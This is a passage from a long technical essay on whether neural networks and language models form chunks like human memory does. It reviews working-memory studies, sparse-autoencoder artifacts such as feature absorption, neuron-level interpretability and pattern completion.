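The scores are additive (4 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 0). The shifts are not, because 2.0 is more than 0.8 + 0.8, and including the baseline makes the gap larger. The centre of mass doesn't depend on whether a head raises or lowers the score, and it divides by the total, so additive effects don't produce additive shifts. The imaginary layer 6 head has no unit for forks and behaves roughly like the knight auditor.

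A network could also have a fork unit that the logit lens doesn't detect, because the lens detects only directions that the output uses to score moves. If layer 4 represented a fork in some other direction and the last layer converted it into a higher score, the interaction would be near zero in the middle layers and positive at the end, as Litman found. The centre of mass doesn't depend on the lens, but it shows only where the influential heads are, not what they represent.

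These experiments also come from one researcher, who tested two small networks and decomposed the scores at only one, very high skill setting. Litman reports that initial results on the other two sizes of Maia-3 show the same shift with skill.

### A more decisive experiment

A better test would look for the fork inside the activations. Monroe and colleagues trained a *transcoder* on layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of Maia-3. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a feed-forward block using a large dictionary of features. They report features for forks and pins, and one for squares where the player's knight can give check, which is half of a royal fork. Litman asked for the transcoder but did not have it by the July experiments.

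*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar feature in another chess network, Leela, for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen. When the feature was active, a hand-written rule for this tactic held 71.5% of the time, but the feature was active in only 11.6% of the cases that satisfied the rule. Lin and colleagues attribute low figures like this to several narrower features each covering part of a tactic. That would fit chunking theory's prediction of many specific units, but such splitting is also a common result of how researchers train the dictionaries used to find features.

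To test whether a feature represents the fork as a whole, researchers could measure it on Litman's four kinds of board. A fork feature should be active when both attacks are present and nearly inactive otherwise. A ReLU can produce this response by accident, so researchers would also have to remove the feature and show that the fork's score falls while the scores for the check alone and the queen attack alone hardly change.

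The removal needs a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* found a direction for pinned pieces in a 270-million-parameter chess network, and altering it changed the network's evaluation. But control tests, including one with a direction for a broader concept, raised doubts about what that change showed. For forks, a suitable control would be an equally large change along a direction for knight moves in general.

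Even a feature that passed these tests might implement a general rule for forks rather than a stored chunk. Researchers could tell which by comparing forks on squares where they are common in the training games with forks on squares where they are rare. The test set should include forks that players missed and forks that lose the knight, so that a feature that only tracks good moves would fail. A general rule would work about equally well on all these forks, while stored chunks should respond more strongly to the common arrangements.

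## Memory limits that networks do not share

A chess player who remembers a common fork as one unit saves space in working memory, which holds only a few items at once. Psychologists usually explain chunking by this limit, and the capacity prediction depends on it. A network limited by something else may gain little from forming the same units.

### Seven items or four

Miller's seven is still about right for digits. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* and found that they could repeat at most 6.88 digits on average. But the usual estimate for working memory, which briefly holds the information a person is using, is now about four items, as Nelson Cowan proposed in 2001. Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026) note in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* that people begin to make mistakes with lists of only five random words.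 One of their reviewers says that researchers now attribute Miller's seven partly to episodic memory, which stores particular events.

Measured capacity also varies between people. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, point out that these differences depend largely on how well people filter out distracting items.

If chunking frees memory, a chunk in a list should also help people remember the rest of the list. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory?*, found this benefit across four experiments. The recoding account predicts it, but redintegration does not, because it repairs only the words inside the chunk. The evidence is less clear for pictures. People remember shapes better when the shapes line up to form an illusory figure, but *How does chunking improve visual working memory?* (Lin, Heisterberg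 and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies disagree about whether this reduces how much people have to store.

In *Chunking improves symbolic sequence processing and relies on working memory gating mechanisms*, people who consistently chunked a sequence improved more than others, and their mental workload fell further. But participants chose their own strategies, and those who relied more on chunking also scored higher on a working memory test, so people with good memories may simply chunk more.

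### Speech that is gone in moments

Christiansen and Chater (2015) argue in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck* that new speech quickly wipes out the memory of earlier speech, so listeners have to recode what they hear at once or lose it. They conclude that people compress speech as early as possible, and do so again at each level, from sounds to words to phrases, because the same problem recurs at each one. They also conclude that listeners use everything they know to predict what comes next, because they can't go back to the original sound to correct a mistake.

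Fading memory may be one of the main reasons human chunks are nested. If so, a network whose memory doesn't fade lacks that reason for nesting.

Endress and Katzir (2016), in *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the now-or-never bottleneck*, reject both the premise and the conclusions. They point out that children can remember a word a month after hearing it once, and that people can learn from things they never consciously noticed. The first point is a weak objection because a child who remembers a word has already recoded its sounds. Learning without awareness is better evidence that tests of explicit recall miss some of the memory people use.

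Endress and Katzir are more convincing about what the bottleneck implies. Several standard parsing algorithms read a sentence step by step, never return to the raw input, and still use an explicit grammar. A listener could also process each word as it arrives without predicting the next one. Fast forgetting may force listeners to recode speech quickly, but it doesn't determine which units they form.

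### Making room by suppressing items

Zhong and colleagues propose how the brain could group new material on the spot. In their simulated network, each item has its own cluster of neurons, and the clusters take turns firing in short bursts. Each burst briefly strengthens the connections inside its cluster, which allows the cluster to fire again later. If its next turn comes too late, the strengthening has faded and the network loses the item. With the settings they chose, the network can keep four clusters active.

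When six items arrived at a steady pace, two dropped out. When the pause after the third item was slightly longer, an extra *chunking cluster* became active during it and suppressed the first three items. A second chunking cluster later did the same to the last three, so only the two chunking clusters had to take turns firing. The suppressed items left a trace in a slower form of strengthening, which takes tens of seconds to decay. When a control signal turned off the first chunking cluster, its three items began firing again alongside the second chunking cluster, making four active clusters.

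Chunks can go inside larger chunks, but there is a limit because retrieval also takes up room. To reach the items at the bottom, the network has to open one chunk at each level above them, and the unopened chunks beside it become active too. If every chunk at level k has cₖ members, and the network can keep C clusters going, then

(c₁ − 1) + (c₂ − 1) + … + (c_K − 1) + 1 ≤ C

number of items = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K

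For a capacity of four, the best arrangements are:

| Levels | Arrangement | Active clusters during retrieval | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four separate items | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Two chunks of three | 1 + 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Two groups of two pairs | 1 + 1 + 2 | 8 |

Splitting in twos gives the largest total. A level with two members uses one place and doubles the total, so two such levels use two places and quadruple it. A single level with three members also uses two places but only triples the total. The maximum is therefore 2^(C−1), or eight items when C is four.

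Zhong and colleagues compared this figure with an experiment that Miller and Selfridge published in 1950, in which people recalled sequences of words that ranged from random to ordinary English. The estimated length of the longest sequence people could recall perfectly grew as the text became more like English, then levelled off near eight words. This estimate is an extrapolation, because people made errors even on the shortest sequences tested.

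The editors of the journal eLife, which published the paper, call its derivation solid but its support for the mechanism incomplete. The reviewers object that Zhong and colleagues decided in advance when the chunking clusters would turn on and off, which is much of what a theory of chunking has to explain. The simulated network would group an odd sequence as readily as a familiar phrase, so it can't explain the main result of the 1950 experiment, that people remember English-like text better. It also forgets the newest items when overloaded, whereas people tend to keep them.

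The memory limit is less relevant to networks than it may seem, because it applies to new groupings that last for seconds. It doesn't cover familiar combinations stored in long-term memory, which are the kind of chunk a language model could learn in training.

### What is scarce in a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no equivalent of the four places in human memory. It keeps an activation for every earlier token, and attention can reach any of them. Vaidya, Turek and Huth, in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), note that transformers can attend to the exact identity of a token hundreds or thousands of positions back as easily as to a nearby one, up to the longest text they accept. All nine language models that Wang and colleagues tested repeated lists of 20 digits perfectly.

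Longer texts take more computation, but an ordinary transformer can't reduce this by grouping tokens, because every token keeps its own position. H-Net reduces it by passing on only the vectors at its boundaries.

A transformer is limited instead by the fixed width of each activation and the amount of text it is trained on. These limits should favour different units than the limited number of places in human memory does.

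Someone with four places gains by merging any items they can later unpack. Remembering BBC as one item frees two places for something else.

A layer with limited width usually does better to represent the parts of a combination separately. For 1,000 verbs and 10 particles such as "up" and "out", it needs 1,010 directions to give each word its own, but 10,000 to give each combination its own. A narrow layer should therefore reuse the parts, and add a direction for a combination only where the parts aren't enough, as in "give up". Merging the parts saves width only when they rarely occur separately, like "Burkina" and "Faso". Superposition makes room for extra directions, but they interfere with one another, so there is still a reason to use fewer. This is consistent with the small networks in which wider layers devoted a larger share of the representation to interactions.

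Limited training favours frequent combinations. A network can learn a special response to "give up" from thousands of examples, but if a phrase appears only twice in training, the network has to combine the phrase's parts. The frequency prediction could therefore hold for a transformer even if the capacity prediction is false.

### Tests of working memory in language models

Some language models still do badly on tests of working memory. In the *n-back* task, a person sees a stream of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave this task to 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their median sensitivity, a score that is zero for guessing, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. As in people, the errors were mostly on *lures*, letters that match a letter close to, but not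 exactly, N places back. At N = 2, the models typically accepted as matches 79% of lures that were one place off and 4% of other non-matches.

The models retained the letters. A probe of their activations at N = 2 could separate true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance. When a model missed a true match at N = 2, its most important attention heads had attended mainly to the wrong place in a median of only 16% of cases. Gong concludes that the models find the right letter but other letters interfere when they use it. This explanation fits the largest model less well, since its main heads had attended elsewhere in 68% of its misses at N = 2.

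Gong also tried two remedies. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05, and partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60. The probe is better evidence for Gong's conclusion than the second result, because partly erasing the wrong letters would also help a model that was attending to the wrong letter.

Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, earlier suggested that attention sets the limit. Gong now finds that this applies only to single-layer transformers. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, likewise found that a two-layer transformer can learn working memory tasks perfectly. They attribute pretrained models' errors to interference, because these models represent several items in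 overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones.

Stronger models may not have this problem on short tests. Wang and colleagues report that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored near-perfectly on all ten of their memory tasks, including n-back up to N = 3. Interference is easier to find when information keeps changing. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models ranging from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters became steadily less accurate as outdated information accumulated, regardless of how much text they could accept.

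Language models also resemble human memory only in some respects. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, found that all 39 of their models retained early information at the expense of recent information, whereas people do the opposite. Xiong and colleagues instead report a bias towards recent items, perhaps because they used different tasks. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that a model made human-like errors when recognising words but had nearly perfect recall.

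Interference could lead a network to chunk, since three groups might compete less than nine letters. But Gong used random consonants, and the models that Wang and colleagues tested made no errors on digit lists, so neither study shows whether grouping helps. Researchers could adapt the design of Thalmann and colleagues by putting B, B, C in a list of changing letters and testing memory for the *other* letters. They would have to enter each letter as a separate token, because a tokenizer may already treat "BBC" as one token.

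Wang and colleagues artificially limited models' memory. In one condition, a model could write only four entries in a notebook and had to answer from the notebook alone. Its scores became more like people's, especially on digit span, but its mistakes did not. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the models with notebooks, which often left off the end of the list. A limit of four entries also differs from a limit of four chunks, because each entry is free text and a model could in principle copy a whole list into one, whether or not the digits form a familiar group.

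### Compression in people and models

Limited memory is one reason to compress information, but compression can also discard detail. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and more than 40 language models make this trade-off. They used 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and scored each way of grouping the items by

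L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about its identity. Eight items split into two groups of four have a complexity of log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and the same items split into four pairs have a complexity of 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in a model) and the centre of its group. A lower L means a better balance between complexity and distortion, and β, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, is the weight given to distortion.

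The models' groups overlapped substantially with people's categories, with a peak score of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Older methods that learn word embeddings from nearby words did about as well as many modern language models, so corpus statistics are probably enough to produce this result. The models were much worse at representing how typical an item is, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

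Shani and colleagues also found that the models' groups had lower L than people's categories, and concluded that models favour compression while people preserve more meaning. Their method made this result likely because they formed the models' groups with k-means, which reduces the same distance that distortion measures. People's categories were never fitted to those embeddings, so they would tend to score worse even if people and models compressed information equally. A fairer comparison would also measure human categories in a space built from people's own judgements of similarity.

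The study concerns categories, which compress information differently from chunks. Someone who remembers only "bird" can't recover which bird it was, whereas someone who remembers "BBC" can recover all three letters. Even if the result were sound, it wouldn't show whether networks and people form the same chunks.

### Networks with a fixed-size memory

Recurrent and state-space networks are a better test of the capacity prediction because the state they carry from one token to the next has a fixed size. They can't retrieve a letter that the state no longer contains.

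Gong trained several such networks on the n-back task. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, with a state of 512 numbers did almost perfectly for every N up to 6. With only 32 numbers, its sensitivity fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N increased. The network's design also mattered, because the sensitivity of another recurrent network barely declined with 32 numbers, while that of a state-space network fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with 512.

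Gong's experiment comes close to testing the capacity prediction, but random letters contain no familiar groups, so it can't show whether a smaller memory leads to more chunking. Someone may have tested that on a state-space network.

A suitable experiment would train networks with different state sizes to repeat lists of 24 letters. If each letter is chosen at random from 20 consonants, it carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so a list carries about 104 bits. A list of eight triples chosen at random from 20 familiar ones carries only about 35 bits. A network with a large state could store every letter separately, while one with a small state would have to use the triples. All the networks would be trained on the same text, so corpus statistics alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

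If chunking frees memory capacity, a familiar triple should help a network recall unrelated letters in the same list, and should help most in networks with small states. Even then, the smallest networks might show no benefit, because they also need capacity to represent the triples.

Researchers could also give a transformer a memory that fades. Wang and colleagues cite work by Thamma and Heilbron in which human-like forgetting improved language learning in transformers. If transformers with fading memory also formed more multi-token units than ordinary transformers trained on the same text, that would be direct evidence that limited memory produces chunks.

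## Sparse features compared with chunks

Researchers allow a sparse autoencoder only a few active features for each activation, while its dictionary may contain tens of thousands. This limit is similar to the four places in human memory. A chess master can hold only a few items at once but has a very large number of patterns in long-term memory. Under such a limit, it helps to merge things that occur together. Some of the chunks in a dictionary may therefore come from the sparse autoencoder and not from the network it describes.

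### Reconstruction and the penalty

A sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, then adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths. For an activation x,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + c

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and e, b and c are other learned numbers. Training adjusts all of these to make the following as small as possible:

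loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once, and none of them would have to mean anything. Researchers usually also keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all the feature strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

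*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes several variants of sparse autoencoders. Some penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, and others set all but the k strongest features to zero.

### Why "red triangle" is cheaper than "red" and "triangle"

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a red triangle by adding them. This network has no unit for the combination. The sum has length √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and a dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

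- With a "red" feature and a "triangle" feature, the strengths add up to 1 + 1 = 2.
- With one "red triangle" feature, the strength is 1.41.

The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, which costs 29% less. If the penalty counts active features, the difference is larger (1 against 2).

Applying the interaction test from the first section to the feature would not expose the problem. Because of the ReLU, the "red triangle" feature can be 1.41 for a red triangle and 0 for red alone, triangle alone or neither. This gives an interaction of 1.41, even though the network's own activations have an interaction of 0.

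Dictionary size limits how many combinations can have their own features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, three colours and three shapes need six features for the parts and nine for the combinations. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, the numbers are 200 and 10,000. A medium-sized dictionary would perform best with added features for the most common combinations, so its features would appear to confirm the frequency prediction even though the network represents every combination as the sum of its parts.

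### Toy networks with known parts

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using networks whose features they knew. Each input combined one of two x features with one of two y features, much like a colour and a shape. A tiny network compressed the four feature values into two numbers, storing the x features as opposite directions on one line and the y features as opposite directions on a perpendicular line. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed activations.

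| Inputs | What the autoencoders found |
|---|---|
| The parts always occur together, with equal strengths | Mostly combinations; only one of five autoencoders found even a single part |
| The parts always occur together, with independent strengths | Almost always the four combinations |
| A part occurs alone in 75% of inputs | The parts more often, but not reliably |

The experiment with equal strengths is weaker evidence than it seems, because all its activations lie on two diagonal lines and nothing in the data identifies the individual parts. A commenter on the post by Anders and colleagues pointed this out, and Anders agreed that the combinations were the true features of that dataset.

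With independent strengths, the penalty can explain the result. If the strengths are a and b, the parts cost a + b, while features along the diagonals cost √2 times the larger of a and b. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average costs are:

| | Parts as features | Combinations as features |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts present | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One part alone | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Combinations give a lower average loss than parts only if a part occurs alone in less than about 22% of inputs. At 75%, the average loss is 0.63 for parts and 0.77 for combinations, so if an autoencoder still learned combinations, training had failed to reach the solution with the lowest loss. A different penalty might not fix that.

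This threshold applies to a dictionary with only four entries. A dictionary with eight could hold both the parts and the combinations, with a lower sparsity penalty than either set alone. Since researchers usually use large dictionaries for language models, some combined features are likely even when the parts often occur separately.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often *splits* into narrower ones. A feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Splitting divides a category into smaller categories, so it provides no evidence about chunks. It is also fairly harmless, because an analyst can find the narrow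 features and combine them.

*Absorption* is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma dictionary that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe could read the first letter from the activation. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. It points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12), but it was about five times as strong as the S feature usually is, so it supplied about as much of that direction as the S feature usually does. Removing the "short" feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but after the researchers had taken out its S component, removing the rest had no significant effect.

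The penalty also explains absorption. "Short" always starts with S, so using separate features for the word and its first letter would incur a penalty of 2, while a single feature that combines them incurs 1.41. The penalty for other words starting with S stays the same. Absorption therefore needs no extra dictionary entry and doesn't increase the penalty for any input, so unlike the combinations in the toy networks, it lowers the total penalty however often the parts occur separately.

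Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case and produced it in a toy experiment with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only with a more general one, the autoencoder stopped activating the general feature whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

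Absorption is a particular problem for research on chunks because a chunk always contains its parts. A feature for "pick up", for example, could absorb the one for "up". The "up" feature would then be inactive inside the phrase even if the network represented the word there in the usual way. Houghton and colleagues used probes to study "up", which avoids this problem. The same experiment with sparse autoencoder features could have seemed to show holistic storage when there was none.

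It could also produce a false negative for nesting. To test whether "pick up" depends on "up", a researcher might remove the "up" feature and check whether this impairs processing of the phrase. If the feature is already inactive, removing it changes nothing, so the phrase will appear not to depend on "up".

### Dictionaries have no natural grain

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries converge on *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2, then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something.

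Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

| Average reconstruction error | "Make sure" feature inactive | "Make sure" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| 768 entries | 2.70 | 3.29 |
| 1,536 entries | 2.23 | 2.52 |

The smaller dictionary's features capture activations especially poorly where the "make sure" feature is active, which is some evidence for a unit covering a phrase. But as with "give up", the activations may differ only because different words are likely to come next, so GPT-2 may not have stored the phrase.

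Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features from a smaller one, as expected if they were combinations. To separate these into components, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. This autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into entries including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

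These pieces explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The other 45% could be specific to each feature, or the second autoencoder could be imprecise. Its pieces may not be indivisible either, since it has its own penalty and a dictionary size the researchers chose.

"Einstein" is also not a chunk in the sense used here, because scientists and famous people are categories that Einstein belongs to, not parts arranged in a familiar order. A composed feature is therefore not necessarily a chunk, even if the network uses it.

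### The comparison with human chunk size

Human chunks, like sparse features, have no fixed size. The chess master in Chase and Simon's study used larger chunks than the beginner, and Sidney Smith chose groups of three binary digits to suit the task. The variable size of features is therefore no reason to reject the comparison with chunks.

Sparse autoencoders resemble people in one respect. Both can have only a few items active at once but can draw on a large store, and both reduce the number of active items by merging those that often occur together. The capacity prediction may well be true of a sparse autoencoder. An experimenter could test it by varying the sparsity penalty while keeping the network and the dictionary size fixed, but the result would not show whether the network itself forms chunks.

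The similarity in grain size between chunks and sparse features is mostly verbal. A person's chunks change when they learn something or take on a different task, whereas a dictionary's features change when a researcher chooses a different dictionary size, even though the network stays the same. Measurements of human chunks also depend somewhat on the method, but Chase and Simon could check theirs against the relations between chess pieces, and features need a similar independent check.

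*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores often can't distinguish features a network has learned from artifacts that also appear when its weights are random. A better check for combined features would start with artificial activations made by adding up parts, with each pair of parts occurring together as often as it does in real text. Any combined features that a dictionary found in these activations would come from the sparsity penalty. Researchers could then see whether the real network's activations produce more combined features.

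### Dictionaries with several levels

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder is meant to reduce splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, so the smallest has to cover as much as it can with a few general features.

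The example of "short" shows why this should help. Suppose the small dictionary has only the "starts with S" feature, and the full dictionary adds one for "short".

| On the token "short" | Error, small dictionary | Error, full dictionary | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The S feature is active | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The "short" feature has absorbed it | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Absorption now adds 1 to the total error and lowers the sparsity penalty by only 0.59 × λ. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003 in their toy experiments, and at a value like that the added error would far outweigh the reduction in the penalty. But this arrangement does not prevent absorption when both features belong to the same level.

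*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that these autoencoders tend to score at or near the top in tests of sparse probing and of removing a chosen concept, but that they aren't guaranteed to learn the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity. A feature that depends on the autoencoder's training run is a poor candidate for a unit the network itself uses.

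Researchers also lack a good measure of how many features are combinations. *Tree SAE* (2026), which introduces another hierarchical dictionary, averages the cosine similarity between each feature and its most similar neighbour. If all the parts in the example of colours and shapes are perpendicular, this score is 0 for a dictionary of parts and 0.5 for a dictionary of combinations, because "red triangle" and "red square" share "red". But features with related meanings would also raise the score, even if they shared no parts.

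The levels in these dictionaries run from general to specific, for example from "starts with S" to "short", or from mathematics to algebra. Chunks nest from part to whole. "York" is part of "New York Times", not a more general version of it. A Matryoshka dictionary with neatly organised levels would therefore not confirm the nesting prediction, even though its levels and chunks are both called "nested".

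### One token or a stretch of text

Ordinary sparse autoencoders, like the unsupervised method of Wu and colleagues, ignore the order of the activations. A feature can still respond to a phrase, but it marks the phrase at only one token, much like the units at the last token of a word split into several tokens.

Another difficulty is identifying the order of a chunk's parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a toy transformer that copies pairs of items and has no separate feature for their order. The model encodes order in the relative strength of the items' features. An analyst who recorded only which features were active would miss the order.

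Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, designed dictionaries whose features stay active for longer. They argue that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while one for plural nouns should be active only on words such as "plants". Their dictionaries had 16,000 features, with about 20 active per token. They reserved 20% of the features for slowly changing information and trained them to reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka dictionary.

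An additional term in the loss compares the slow features at one token with those at the token before it, and with those from other texts in the same training batch:

extra loss = −log [exp(s_same) / sum of exp(s) over all texts in the batch]

Here s is the cosine between two lists of feature strengths, and s_same is its value for the token's own text. With two texts, the loss is 0.37 if the cosine is 0.9 for the same text and 0.1 for the other, and 0.69 if both are 0.5. Training therefore makes feature strengths more alike for neighbouring tokens and less alike for tokens from different texts.

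Bhalla and colleagues tested the dictionaries on activations from Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. The slow features grouped tokens from exam questions by subject, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech. Probes identified the subject much better from these dictionaries than from ordinary or Matryoshka ones, and identified the part of speech about as well from all of them. Bhalla and colleagues also joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the *Bhagavad Gita* into one sequence. The slow features changed where one text ended and the next began, while features in the Matryoshka dictionary changed with almost every token.

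These features cover stretches of text that share a topic, not phrases. A chunk's feature should stay active within a familiar phrase and change at its end, but the extra loss discourages change between any two neighbouring tokens, even where a phrase ends. These dictionaries may therefore be worse than ordinary ones at capturing phrases. A more suitable design would have to learn where to allow a change, as H-Net learns where to divide text.

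### Neurons in 2026

Researchers turned to dictionary learning mainly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, could explain this, and Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that it can arise in small networks if few features are active at once.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately and calls each one a *pole*. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The paper says these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

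*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two unrelated things, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

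*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, measured how many neurons matter at once. The model it studied sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear function, people can't read a list that long, so researchers would still need a way to group them.

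The main advantage of neurons for research on chunks is that they are part of the network. Researchers don't choose their number or add a penalty afterwards, so a neuron that responds to a phrase can't be an artifact of dictionary training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This neuron could represent a familiar phrase or a category of expressions with the same meaning. Testing it on the same words in a different order would help distinguish the two.

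The level of detail that neurons represent isn't fixed either. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks therefore merge similar things into broader categories, whereas under the capacity prediction they should merge parts that occur together.

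A neuron with one function also need not correspond to one familiar item. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) reports that the days of the week share a core set of neurons and differ in a few others. The neuron that adds "John" for John the Ripper supplies only one word of that name. If the model has a unit for the whole name, it probably involves several neurons, and researchers would still have to show that they function as a unit.

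## Steering a network through its units

If several neurons together represent the name "John the Ripper", switching on some of them should activate the rest. This process is called *pattern completion*, and people's chunks tend to work this way. For example, a listener who hears "BBC" with a cough over the second letter still knows what the speaker said. In the redintegration account from the first section, long-term knowledge fills in the faded words of a familiar phrase through the same process.

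If partly activated network units also complete themselves, steering should be fairly easy, because a researcher would need to activate only part of a unit.

### What completion would look like

Suppose ten neurons influence one another so that each is on at the next step if at least four are on now. If a researcher switches on three, all ten are off a step later, but switching on four turns on all ten. Switching on some of the neurons therefore either activates the whole group or has no lasting effect. In a network that only adds up contributions, switching on three of the ten would instead produce 30% of the full effect.

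People sometimes recall only part of a chunk, so chunking research doesn't strictly require such a sharp threshold. A gradual response would be evidence against all-or-none completion, but not against chunks in general.

The completion also has to happen in the network's activations, because completed text is not evidence that the network completed a unit. Any decent language model continues "peanut butter and" with "jelly", since "jelly" is the likely next word.

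### Swapping the state of a small network

Wu and colleagues first intervened on small recurrent networks, whose recurring hidden states they had found by clustering. They replaced a network's hidden state with the typical state from another point in the sequence, a method they call *grafting*. In one example, the network had read A after a run of Es and was about to predict B. When they grafted in the state for A and supplied the letter B, the network predicted C. When they grafted in the state for C and supplied D, it predicted E, the filler letter that normally follows ABCD.

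This shows that the hidden state affects the prediction, but the experiment could hardly have failed, because a recurrent network given its usual state for C and the letter D as input will do what it usually does after CD. The researchers also replaced the entire state, so the network had no missing part to fill in.

The simple network in these experiments couldn't have completed a pattern anyway. It had 12 hidden units and updated them by

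new state = W × (current letter, previous state) + b

where W and b are learned numbers. There is no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so the letters' contributions to the hidden state simply add up. Half a push always moves the later states half as far. In the interaction test from the first section, any two letters would score exactly zero, both in the hidden state and in the logits. So although the network's states recur whenever ABCD does, it builds ABCD entirely from its parts.

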